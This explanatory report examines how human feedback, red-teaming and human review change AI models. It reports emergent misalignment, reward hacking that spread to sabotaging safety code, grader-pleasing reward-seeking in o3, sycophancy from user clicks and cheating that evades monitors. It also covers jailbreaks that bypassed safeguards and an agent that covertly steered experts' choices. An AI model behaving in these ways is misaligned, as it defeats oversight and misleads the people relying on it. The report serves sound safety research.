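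A reward model trained only on GPT-4o's labels agreed with the human verdict on 74.7% of new pairs of chatbot answers. When humans labelled 6% of the training pairs, agreement rose to 89.6%. For the summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the training pairs. Xu and colleagues describe these results as comparable to those from labelling every pair by hand.

Per human label, the targeted method gained 15.9 times as much accuracy as labelling randomly chosen pairs did on the chatbot answers, and 5.3 times as much on the summaries. This is because, if GPT-4o already agrees with people on about three pairs in four, about three in four randomly placed labels repeat a choice already in the data. Those labels have no influence, even though they cost as much as the others.

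Placing the human labels well wasn't enough, however. Another test started with labels from a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, and the researchers added human labels for about 1,600 pairs of chatbot answers in each of five rounds. In one version, they only added the human labels to the data. In the other, they also counted each human label four times and left out many of the AI labels that were likely to be wrong. The table shows how often the reward model matched the human verdict.

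| Round | No human labels | Human labels simply added | Human labels weighted, doubtful AI labels left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 75.1% | 75.1% | 79.9% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 76.0% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 73.5% | 75.3% | 84.7% |
| 4 | 74.8% | 75.0% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 75.8% | 87.7% |

Adding about 8,000 human labels without other changes barely affected the reward model's accuracy. The same number of labels raised accuracy by nearly 13 points when the researchers gave them more weight and cleaned up the data around them. With those changes, more feedback did help, but the gains shrank from 4.9 points in the first round to 0.1 in the fifth.

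Better labels also produced a better chatbot. Xu and colleagues trained a small model on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The model trained on the targeted labels won 58.1% of the chatbot comparisons, compared with 55.7% for the one trained on a full set of human labels.

The researchers took their "human" labels from the existing collections rather than having people label anything new. They first reversed a quarter of the chatbot labels and a fifth of the summary labels, because a reward model trained on the full set disagreed with them, and then treated the result as the human verdict. Labels already changed to match one reward model are probably easier for another to learn, so annotators working from scratch might need to label more than 6%.

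Reversing a quarter of the original 161,000 labels raised the chatbot's win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% without any further human work. Many of the reversed labels were presumably mistakes, but others may have come from people with unusual, genuine preferences. We can't tell the two apart from a win rate judged by an AI.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Xu and colleagues measured the behaviour that the labels were about, but training can also change behaviour that no one gave feedback on. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave alarming answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training requests explained that the insecure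 code was for a computer security class. The code had the same kind of flaws in both cases, so the difference came from the context in which the model supplied them.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues saw a similar spread at OpenAI when they fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's score on a health test fell by 0.35, as one would expect, and its score on general questions about alignment (roughly, whether a model acts as people intend) fell by 0.46.

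Their main question was whether good conduct spreads in the same way. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A second model got the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests that had not supplied any of the training data, and its scores were 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. One improvement was on a test of deception in the use of software tools, although the researchers had not trained for good conduct with tools.

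In a stricter version, the 5% consisted entirely of conversations about health. The resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests, most of them outside medicine. For example, the score on a test of whether a model avoids cheating on coding tasks it cannot solve honestly rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

Five per cent is a small share of a large training run, but it could still be a great many conversations. The effect also varies between models. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on the others they tried. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

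### A page of criteria

Written principles can also influence many answers with little human labour. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people still choose the principles but no longer have to read and compare harmful answers themselves.

Jagadeesh and colleagues used a more detailed version of the same idea. They defined fifteen traits and twelve subject areas, such as law, education and engineering, and had a language model write a realistic conversation for a given trait and area. Each conversation has its own criteria. In one, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a VIP visit in 50 minutes, which would mean updating the robots' software while most of them are working. Under the criteria, the best response is the least risky option that would work, and if an update is needed, it should begin with a small trial that has a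 clear point at which to abort. A person could write the fifteen trait descriptions in an afternoon, though choosing the right fifteen would take longer.

To separate the effect of the criteria from that of the data, the researchers then trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and for following instructions. This model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while the model trained with the trait criteria improved significantly on seven. Both models had the same amount of training, so the difference must come from the reward criteria. This is good evidence of influence, and of control too, since the scores moved in the direction the researchers wanted.

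The result also suggests why a lot of vague feedback can have so little effect. An annotator asked to choose the more "helpful" plan for the robots might well pick the one that gets the lights changed fastest. Similarly, Shen and colleagues suggest that carefully written examples could teach automated judges to make fine distinctions, such as between a request for a review and a request for a *critical* review.

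### Clicks that favoured flattery

OpenAI had plenty of user feedback when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signals for GPT-4o, but this feedback seems to have made the model too flattering. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. It later explained that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

The danger comes from how training combines signals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the developer's main signal, while the flattering one wins by 3 points on users' clicks. If the clicks have weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer's overall lead is

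3*w* − (1 − *w*) = 4*w* − 1.

The candid answer wins by 0.2 when clicks have a weight of 20%, but the flattering answer wins by 0.2 when the weight is 30%. The number of clicks does not appear in the formula, so collecting ten times as many would not change the weight at which the flattering answer starts to win. The work that went into the main signal would also be the same whichever answer won.

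OpenAI has not shown that the clicks alone caused the flattery, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data. Training a version with every change except the clicks would have shown how much the clicks contributed.

OpenAI's checks before launch had a similar weakness. No test in its launch process specifically measured flattery. The trial with users measured whether people liked the new model, and people who like being flattered would say they did. Users' approval had helped both to train the model and to clear it for launch. The only check without this problem came from the testers who thought the model felt slightly off.

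### Good behaviour that stays in the test

Feedback can also work as intended in the situations it covers and fail elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating could succeed. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways, including by trying to sabotage code for safety research. After the researchers applied ordinary RLHF with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it works through a job on its own with software tools.

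The ratings improved behaviour in the chats but not in the agentic tasks, so an overseer who tested only the chats would have overestimated their effect. When the safety training included more varied situations, behaviour also improved in the agentic tasks.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's later finding that a small set of chat transcripts about ethical dilemmas eliminated harmful choices on one agentic test. The two experiments differ in at least two ways. The later transcripts dealt with hard ethical choices, which ordinary chat ratings may rarely cover, and the earlier model had already earned rewards for cheating on coding tasks. Chat feedback evidently carries over to agentic work in some cases but not others, so a developer who wants to claim influence over agentic behaviour has to measure it on agentic tasks.

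A model may also behave well in tests because training has taught it to do whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves just like one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore set what the grader rewards against what the developers intend.

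They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on invented documents that resembled news articles, academic papers and textbooks. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. For the other copy they reversed the two. Both copies then faced a coding task in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it can't finish without the tool. The measure is a difference between two rates:

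grader gap = rate of broken promises when the grader rewards completion − rate when the grader rewards honesty.

In each case, the leadership wants the opposite of what the grader rewards. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and one influenced by neither would have a gap near zero.

Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the results for two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one training run:

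| Version of the model | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the documents indicated that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version broke its promise 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the earlier version. But it also broke its promise far more often when the documents indicated the opposite. If the model recognised an honesty test, a developer could therefore see its score improve while its honesty became more dependent on the test.

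The researchers checked their method on models whose tendencies they knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward-hack had an average gap of 86 points on a coding-style test, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They also fine-tuned models to favour the user, the grader or the leadership. On short coding tasks, the measure correctly identified which of these each model favoured.

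These versions of o3 were trained for capability, with no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two training runs may have differed in length, variety or some other way that matters. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

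Test results can also make a model look less aligned than it is. OpenAI has described how a model might correctly recognise an alignment test but fail it because it wrongly concludes that the test rewards obedience, even to dangerous instructions.

### Why a habit of pleasing the grader might spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. More varied training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that it makes reward-seeking more likely.

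Suppose a developer trains a model on ten kinds of task, with 100 attempts at each. A habit that helps with only one kind, such as a trick for passing one set of coding tests, can be rewarded in at most 100 attempts, while a habit of working out what the grader wants can be rewarded in all 1,000. If the developer had spent all 1,000 attempts on that one kind of task, the narrow trick could have been rewarded just as often. In the toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out rare, as long as the training is varied enough.

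If real training works the same way, this is difficult to reconcile with the Anthropic researchers' finding that more varied safety training made good conduct spread further. But both could be true. If people reward honesty in a hundred different settings, the model may learn to be honest or learn that graders like honesty, and either would earn the same rewards.

The same doubt applies to the 44 improved tests at OpenAI. Jagadeesh and colleagues have some evidence against it. When they began health conversations with a prompt that steered the model towards bad medical guidance, the ordinary model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. A model that merely did whatever the prompt seemed to call for would presumably have fallen further. Still, a model might recognise these as tests too. Running the grader-gap experiment on the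 trait-trained model would be a more direct check.

### What predicts influence better than volume

The effect of further training depends a good deal on who or what checks the answers. Shen and colleagues compared their checkers over the course of training. When a program could verify the answer, for instance by running the model's code, test scores rose until the end. When a judge model could compare the answer with a known solution, scores rose until about step 2,800. When the judge had only an earlier model's best attempt for comparison, scores rose until about step 2,100 and then began to fall.

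The form of the question can also matter, even with the same sort of checker. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained AI models to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When the reward was a score for a single investigation, the auditors learned to produce alarming findings or state conclusions they hadn't established. Rewards worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same target. But the researchers also had to include targets with no hidden bad behaviour, because the auditors otherwise raised too many false alarms, and more examples of badly behaved targets could not have taught them when to clear a model.

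Gaps in checking can also create new faults. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising a model for the cheating a monitor detects can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

Of these features, clear criteria probably have the strongest evidence, because Jagadeesh and colleagues changed only the reward and held the conversations and the amount of training fixed. Placement also has direct support from Xu and colleagues' comparison with random labels, although there is doubt about how human the labels were. Coverage is harder to judge. Feedback from a wider range of situations seems to change behaviour in a wider range of situations, but the o3 results suggest the change might not last once the grading ends.

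More feedback also helps most by widening coverage. A hundred thousand ratings can cover situations that a thousand would miss, such as rare drug interactions or long agentic tasks, if the developer spreads them across different kinds of situations. The same number of ratings of everyday chat would miss those situations and might cost just as much.

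## When does red-teaming change a model?

Ordinary ratings tend to miss rare and hostile uses, so developers pay red-teamers to look for them. Finding a fault doesn't fix it, though. For the work to have a lasting effect, five things have to happen:

1. A tester finds a fault.
2. Someone ranks it as serious enough to fix.
3. The developer changes the model's training, the filters around the model, or the terms of release.
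4. Testers try the same attack again, along with variations on it.
5. The fix carries over to the next version.

The red-teaming hours that developers report measure only the effort put into the first step.

### A finding that took a model offline

In June 2026, Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5 and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone on 12 June. Anthropic then trained a new classifier (an automated system that screens requests and answers), which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of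 cases. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

Amazon's report had a lot of influence, since Anthropic presumably would not have suspended the model or trained that classifier without it. But the new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

The report's effect had little to do with how serious Anthropic thought the fault was. The company considered it minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in calling the fault minor, and the industry had no agreed scale for checking that judgement. Anthropic and partners including Amazon are now drafting one, which would rate jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how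 many kinds of attack they work for, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could find them. Amazon's finding would probably score low on the first criterion, yet the model was unavailable for 19 days.

A finding may lead to no fix if the developer rejects it. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

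A later policy change can also undo a fix. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. Anthropic reasoned that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. If Amazon's researchers were working from source code, Anthropic now allows some of what it blocked in July.

### Blocking an attack or changing the model

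A developer can usually block a jailbreak faster by adjusting the filters than by retraining the model, but filters leave the model unchanged.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for *universal* jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned. With the safeguards on, the best one let an attacker complete 10.0% of tasks on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities. After OpenAI added more safeguards, the same attack succeeded on none. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. The fall from 10% to zero is therefore good evidence that the new safeguards stopped this attack.

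Blocking a jailbreak is much stronger evidence that a model will resist that attack than that it will resist the next one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, then launched the model, although AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

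OpenAI had put much of its effort into the filters, and GPT-5.6 Sol's own resistance to jailbreaks, which matters most when a filter fails, hardly improved. OpenAI later compared several models on a fixed set of jailbreaks. Sol, the most capable model in its family, withstood 59% of the cyber jailbreaks, about the same as GPT-5.5's 57%, and 5.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks, down from 11.5%. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 91.5% on cyber and 97.3% on biology, which OpenAI attributes to new training techniques.

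OpenAI also has to train some of its filters separately for each model, because they monitor patterns of activity inside the model that differ from one model to another. For Astra, it reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and found no material regressions. Systematic variations on known attacks produced no working exploits on its benchmark. A fresh search found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added fixes for them.

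### Holding back a release

Testing can also change when a model comes out and who may use it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. Evaluations had shown that Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

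These tests mainly measured what the model could do, and they were not the only reason for the delay. Earlier that summer, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into another organisation's systems, and OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks afterwards.

OpenAI's safety framework already required stronger safeguards for a model at this level of ability, which it calls Critical, so the company had committed in advance to act on evidence that Astra had reached it. The testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off seem to have had no such rule to cite. Findings probably have more influence when a developer has committed beforehand to a response, although OpenAI still judges for itself whether a model has reached the Critical level.

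### The charge of security theatre

Red-teaming gained official support before people had agreed on what it involved. A US executive order on AI mentioned it eight times but left open who should do it, what they should look for and what should happen to the results. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Only half had led to published examples of harmful behaviour. Testers with little time sometimes kept testing for one kind of fault because it was easy to produce, so harder kinds could go untested.

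Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verged on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them safer. They accepted that companies might be using red-teaming effectively in private. They proposed questions for future exercises, including who is responsible for fixing a fault and how anyone will check that the fix works.

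Later writers have tended to defend red-teaming while sharing some of the doubts. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls it a small part of the tools that AI safety needs, and complains that testers focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models. Microsoft's account of its own work, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts work. Microsoft's testers imitate real attacks on whole products, which partly answers the complaint about narrowness. The company also recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, because it thinks securing AI systems will never be complete. However, the number of products tested is a measure of effort and doesn't show how many of them became safer.

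### What developers report

Recent system cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks, answer some of these questions. The table draws on Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and on later cards from both companies. A GPU-hour here is one hour of computing on an Nvidia A100 chip or the equivalent, so 700,000 GPU-hours would take a single chip about 80 years.

| Model | Stated effort | Findings | Change linked to them |
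|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | About 100,000 attempts in a public contest, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on single tasks | None reported |
| GPT-5.6 | Over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated attacks | Best attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks | New safeguards cut this to 0% |
| GPT-5.6 | Four outside firms, for over a month | Number not given | All fixed before launch |
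| Claude Fable 5.1 | One outside firm, 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | 11 possible breaks, none universal | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 200,000 GPU-hours, a partial count | Further jailbreaks | Fixes added |

Other cards describe the effort more loosely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions targeted red-teaming and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes giving outside evaluators an early version of the model to attack. It also reports a 30% failure rate on a test of harmful agentic requests, a fault xAI had not removed when it published the card.

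GPU-hour figures are a poor guide to how well a model resists attack. Astra was far more resistant than GPT-5.6, yet its figure is lower, partly because it leaves out much of the work and partly because OpenAI's automated attackers had become more efficient.

The number of hours people spend red-teaming is also uncertain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's filters withstood universal jailbreaks through an estimated 4,720 hours of red-teaming, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies on testers' reports of their own hours, which may have inflated it. For the successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) excludes queries from users whose requests the filter rarely blocked, since those users might have joined for some other purpose.

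What counts as a finding also depends on the developer. The firm Trajectory Labs reported the 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that in every case the model had given only help that Anthropic's policy allows. In four cases, however, the testers got a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the missing parts. Anthropic expects weaker models could have done about as well unaided. Under a stricter policy, the same 74 hours of testing might have produced four failures.

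### Public competitions

Competitions with prizes attract many more attempts than most companies could organise. In 2025, the security company Gray Swan and AISI held one that covered 22 AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attacks succeeded. A later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), tested 13 models and hid their names so that participants would not favour particular ones. The competition has become a regular event, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds as late as August 2026.

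One approach can succeed many times, so 60,000 successes don't amount to 60,000 separate faults. The organisers also can't repair other companies' models. But the entries can stay useful after the contest ends. Gray Swan adds them to benchmarks and has trained an automated attacker, Shade, partly on techniques from its competitions. When Gray Swan ran Shade against Fable 5.1, Shade got useful information on two of 200 harmful or borderline questions. Someone who entered a contest in 2025 may therefore have helped to test a model built later.

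### What a clean result proves

Testers sometimes find nothing, and how much this proves depends on how many times they tried. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time, independently of the other times. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

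because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If people use the system ten million times a day, that would mean up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but these trials can't establish that. Lowering the upper limit to one failure a day would take 30 million clean trials.

The bound also applies only to what the testers tried. If OpenAI tested its improved safeguards on all 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, its result of zero successes would put the success rate of that jailbreak on similar tasks below about 0.2%, but it would give no bound for a different jailbreak.

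Trials are often not independent either. If 30 testers each repeat one approach 100 times, they have made 3,000 attempts but tried only 30 approaches. Even if all 30 fail, up to about one in ten untried approaches could still work.

Users may also ask different questions than the testers do. Suppose one question in 1,000 is about a dangerous combination of medicines. A sample of 3,000 typical questions will contain about three of these, and three good answers are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63% on that subject.

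OpenAI has tried to bring its tests closer to ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and graded the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy, or 860 a day if the model wrote ten million replies daily. This estimate is more informative than finding no violations on invented questions, though people may use a new model differently from the old one.

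### Attackers don't behave like a random sample

The 3/*n* bound is least useful against attackers, because they can keep trying until something works. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. They can then reuse and share that attack, which may work far more than 0.1% of the time.

The Fable 5 contest shows how misleading the bound could be. With about 100,000 attempts and no universal jailbreak, the bound would put the success rate below 0.003%. But the participants couldn't automate their attacks through direct access to the model, or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after the filters blocked them. Real attackers would not have to follow these rules. The participants also attacked an older model, Opus 4.8, with similar but not identical safeguards. Anthropic's automated attacker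 could go back to an earlier point in a conversation, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks. The two results don't conflict, because completing one task is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

The time attackers need is a more useful measure than a failure rate. Anthropic expects Fable 5's filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and plans to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. AISI's testers took a few hours to get answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one. They were still working on it when Anthropic released the model.

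## Do reviewers correct AI systems in experiments?

Unlike red-teamers, reviewers judge one output at a time. An override influences that output, but improves the result only if the AI was wrong and the reviewer is right.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every decision, notices 40% of the errors, and overrides 75% of the errors noticed. That fixes 30 decisions (100 × 0.40 × 0.75). The reviewer also wrongly overrides 3% of the 900 correct decisions, adding 27 errors. The log records 57 overrides, but errors have fallen only from 100 to 97.

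Write *e* for the share of decisions the AI gets wrong, *n* for the share of those errors the reviewer notices, *o* for the share of noticed errors the reviewer overrides, and *f* for the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overrides. The net gain per decision is

*e* × *n* × *o* − (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The gain depends heavily on how good the AI is, even if the reviewer never changes:

| AI errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors fixed | Correct decisions spoilt | Net gain |
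|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 120 | 18 | 102 |
| 200 | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| 100 | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| 50 | 15 | 28.5 | −13.5 |

The reviewer does the same amount of work in every row, but the review does more harm than good once the AI makes fewer than about 91 errors per 1,000. A developer that improves its model without changing the review process could therefore end up with a process that makes results worse.

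This assumes that all errors are equally serious and that only two answers are possible. A hospital might accept 27 unnecessary follow-up scans to catch 30 cancers it would otherwise have missed. With more than two possible answers, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another.

### An agent with a randomly chosen preference

Some decisions have no single right answer, so counting errors can't show who really made them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026.

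The study recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with whether one thing causes another. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much the cooperative's advisory service for farms raised productivity, then recommend either extending the service to every farm or closing it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the cooperative's board wanted a gain of roughly 3–4%.

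Along the way, the analysts made four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to adjust for differences between farms or compare how farms changed over time
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the service
- whether to count every farm equally or weight farms by production

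For each of the four decisions about method, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that a hidden prompt instructed the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts, who did not know about the coin flips, chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four decisions about method.

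If the agent had recommended whatever it rated best, 86% agreement might have meant only that good analysts and a good agent tend to reach the same view. The coin flip removes that explanation. Call the two options A and B. Let *a* be the share of analysts who choose A when the agent favours A, and *b* the share who choose A when it favours B. The two groups are alike on average in everything except the agent's preference, so *a* − *b* measures the agent's influence. If the groups are equal in size, the rate of agreement with the agent is

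½ × [*a* + (1 − *b*)] = ½ + ½ × (*a* − *b*).

Suppose 80% of analysts would choose A whatever the agent said. Then *a* and *b* are both 80%, and the rate of agreement is 50%. If the agent has no influence, agreement is 50% however popular one option is. The observed 86% corresponds to a gap of 72 percentage points between the groups, which is the effect Herdagdelen and colleagues report.

For the final recommendation, the gap was only 17 points. This result is uncertain, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the agent's preference had no effect. But the recommendation also depended on the earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four decisions about method correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A manager who checked only whether the analyst had agreed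 with the agent's final advice would have missed most of the agent's influence.

### Whose decision the analysts thought it was

When the analysts later justified their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, although 77% repeated its arguments, sometimes almost word for word. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory of their choices doesn't explain these answers. KIberblick adds that analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the rest.

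Many of the analysts may have had no opinion for the agent to overturn. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But analysts who had already chosen a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other. That was 53 points more often than when the agent agreed with them, which implies that about 7% switched in that case.

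The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 people had started. Most importantly, they had told the agent to take a side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. An agent without that instruction might argue less one-sidedly, but it would still favour some options. In a separate check, an uninstructed agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams relied on such an agent, their analyses could agree because it tends to make the same choices, and readers might mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

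Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake in itself, and working with it may have helped the analysts. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to work with or without the agent, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Even if the agent caused the whole improvement, the analysts still had less influence over how the work was done.

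### Doctors and a failing AI

In medical experiments, researchers usually know the right answer, so they can tell whether following the AI was a mistake. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI helping them had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations to get steadily worse. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then on 60%, 50% and finally none.

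In the first block of ten recordings, participants were right about 81% of the time and would have done better by accepting every recommendation. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong, and participants rejected it and answered correctly 58% of the time. Half the participants had to judge each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation, and these first judgements stayed about equally accurate throughout. In the last three blocks, participants' final answers were less accurate than these first judgements, so they would have done better without the AI.

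Having people judge before they see the AI's recommendation is a common proposal for preventing *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It gave no overall benefit in this experiment. On the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong, people who judged first gave the right final answer 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Anyone who changed an answer to match the AI's on those recordings replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

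It would be unfair to blame all of this on carelessness. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. The AI is right and the physician wrong in 19.2% of cases (0.96 × 0.20), while the reverse happens in 3.2% (0.04 × 0.80). So when they disagree, the AI is right six times out of seven. Someone who believed the 96% figure had good reason to defer to the AI.

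The number of disagreements should have made participants suspicious. On those figures, a physician would expect to disagree with the AI on about two recordings in ten, but would disagree on about eight if the AI were always wrong. Yet only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes. Schlicker and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI.

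The last block also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction, so the experiment can't show which fault produced that block's results. A real system might fail less drastically, which would probably be harder to notice.

Forming a view before seeing the AI's suggestion may help in other settings. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more when they saw the suggestion first. People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy might explain part of the difference, since someone who trusts the 96% figure has a reason to abandon even a carefully formed opinion.

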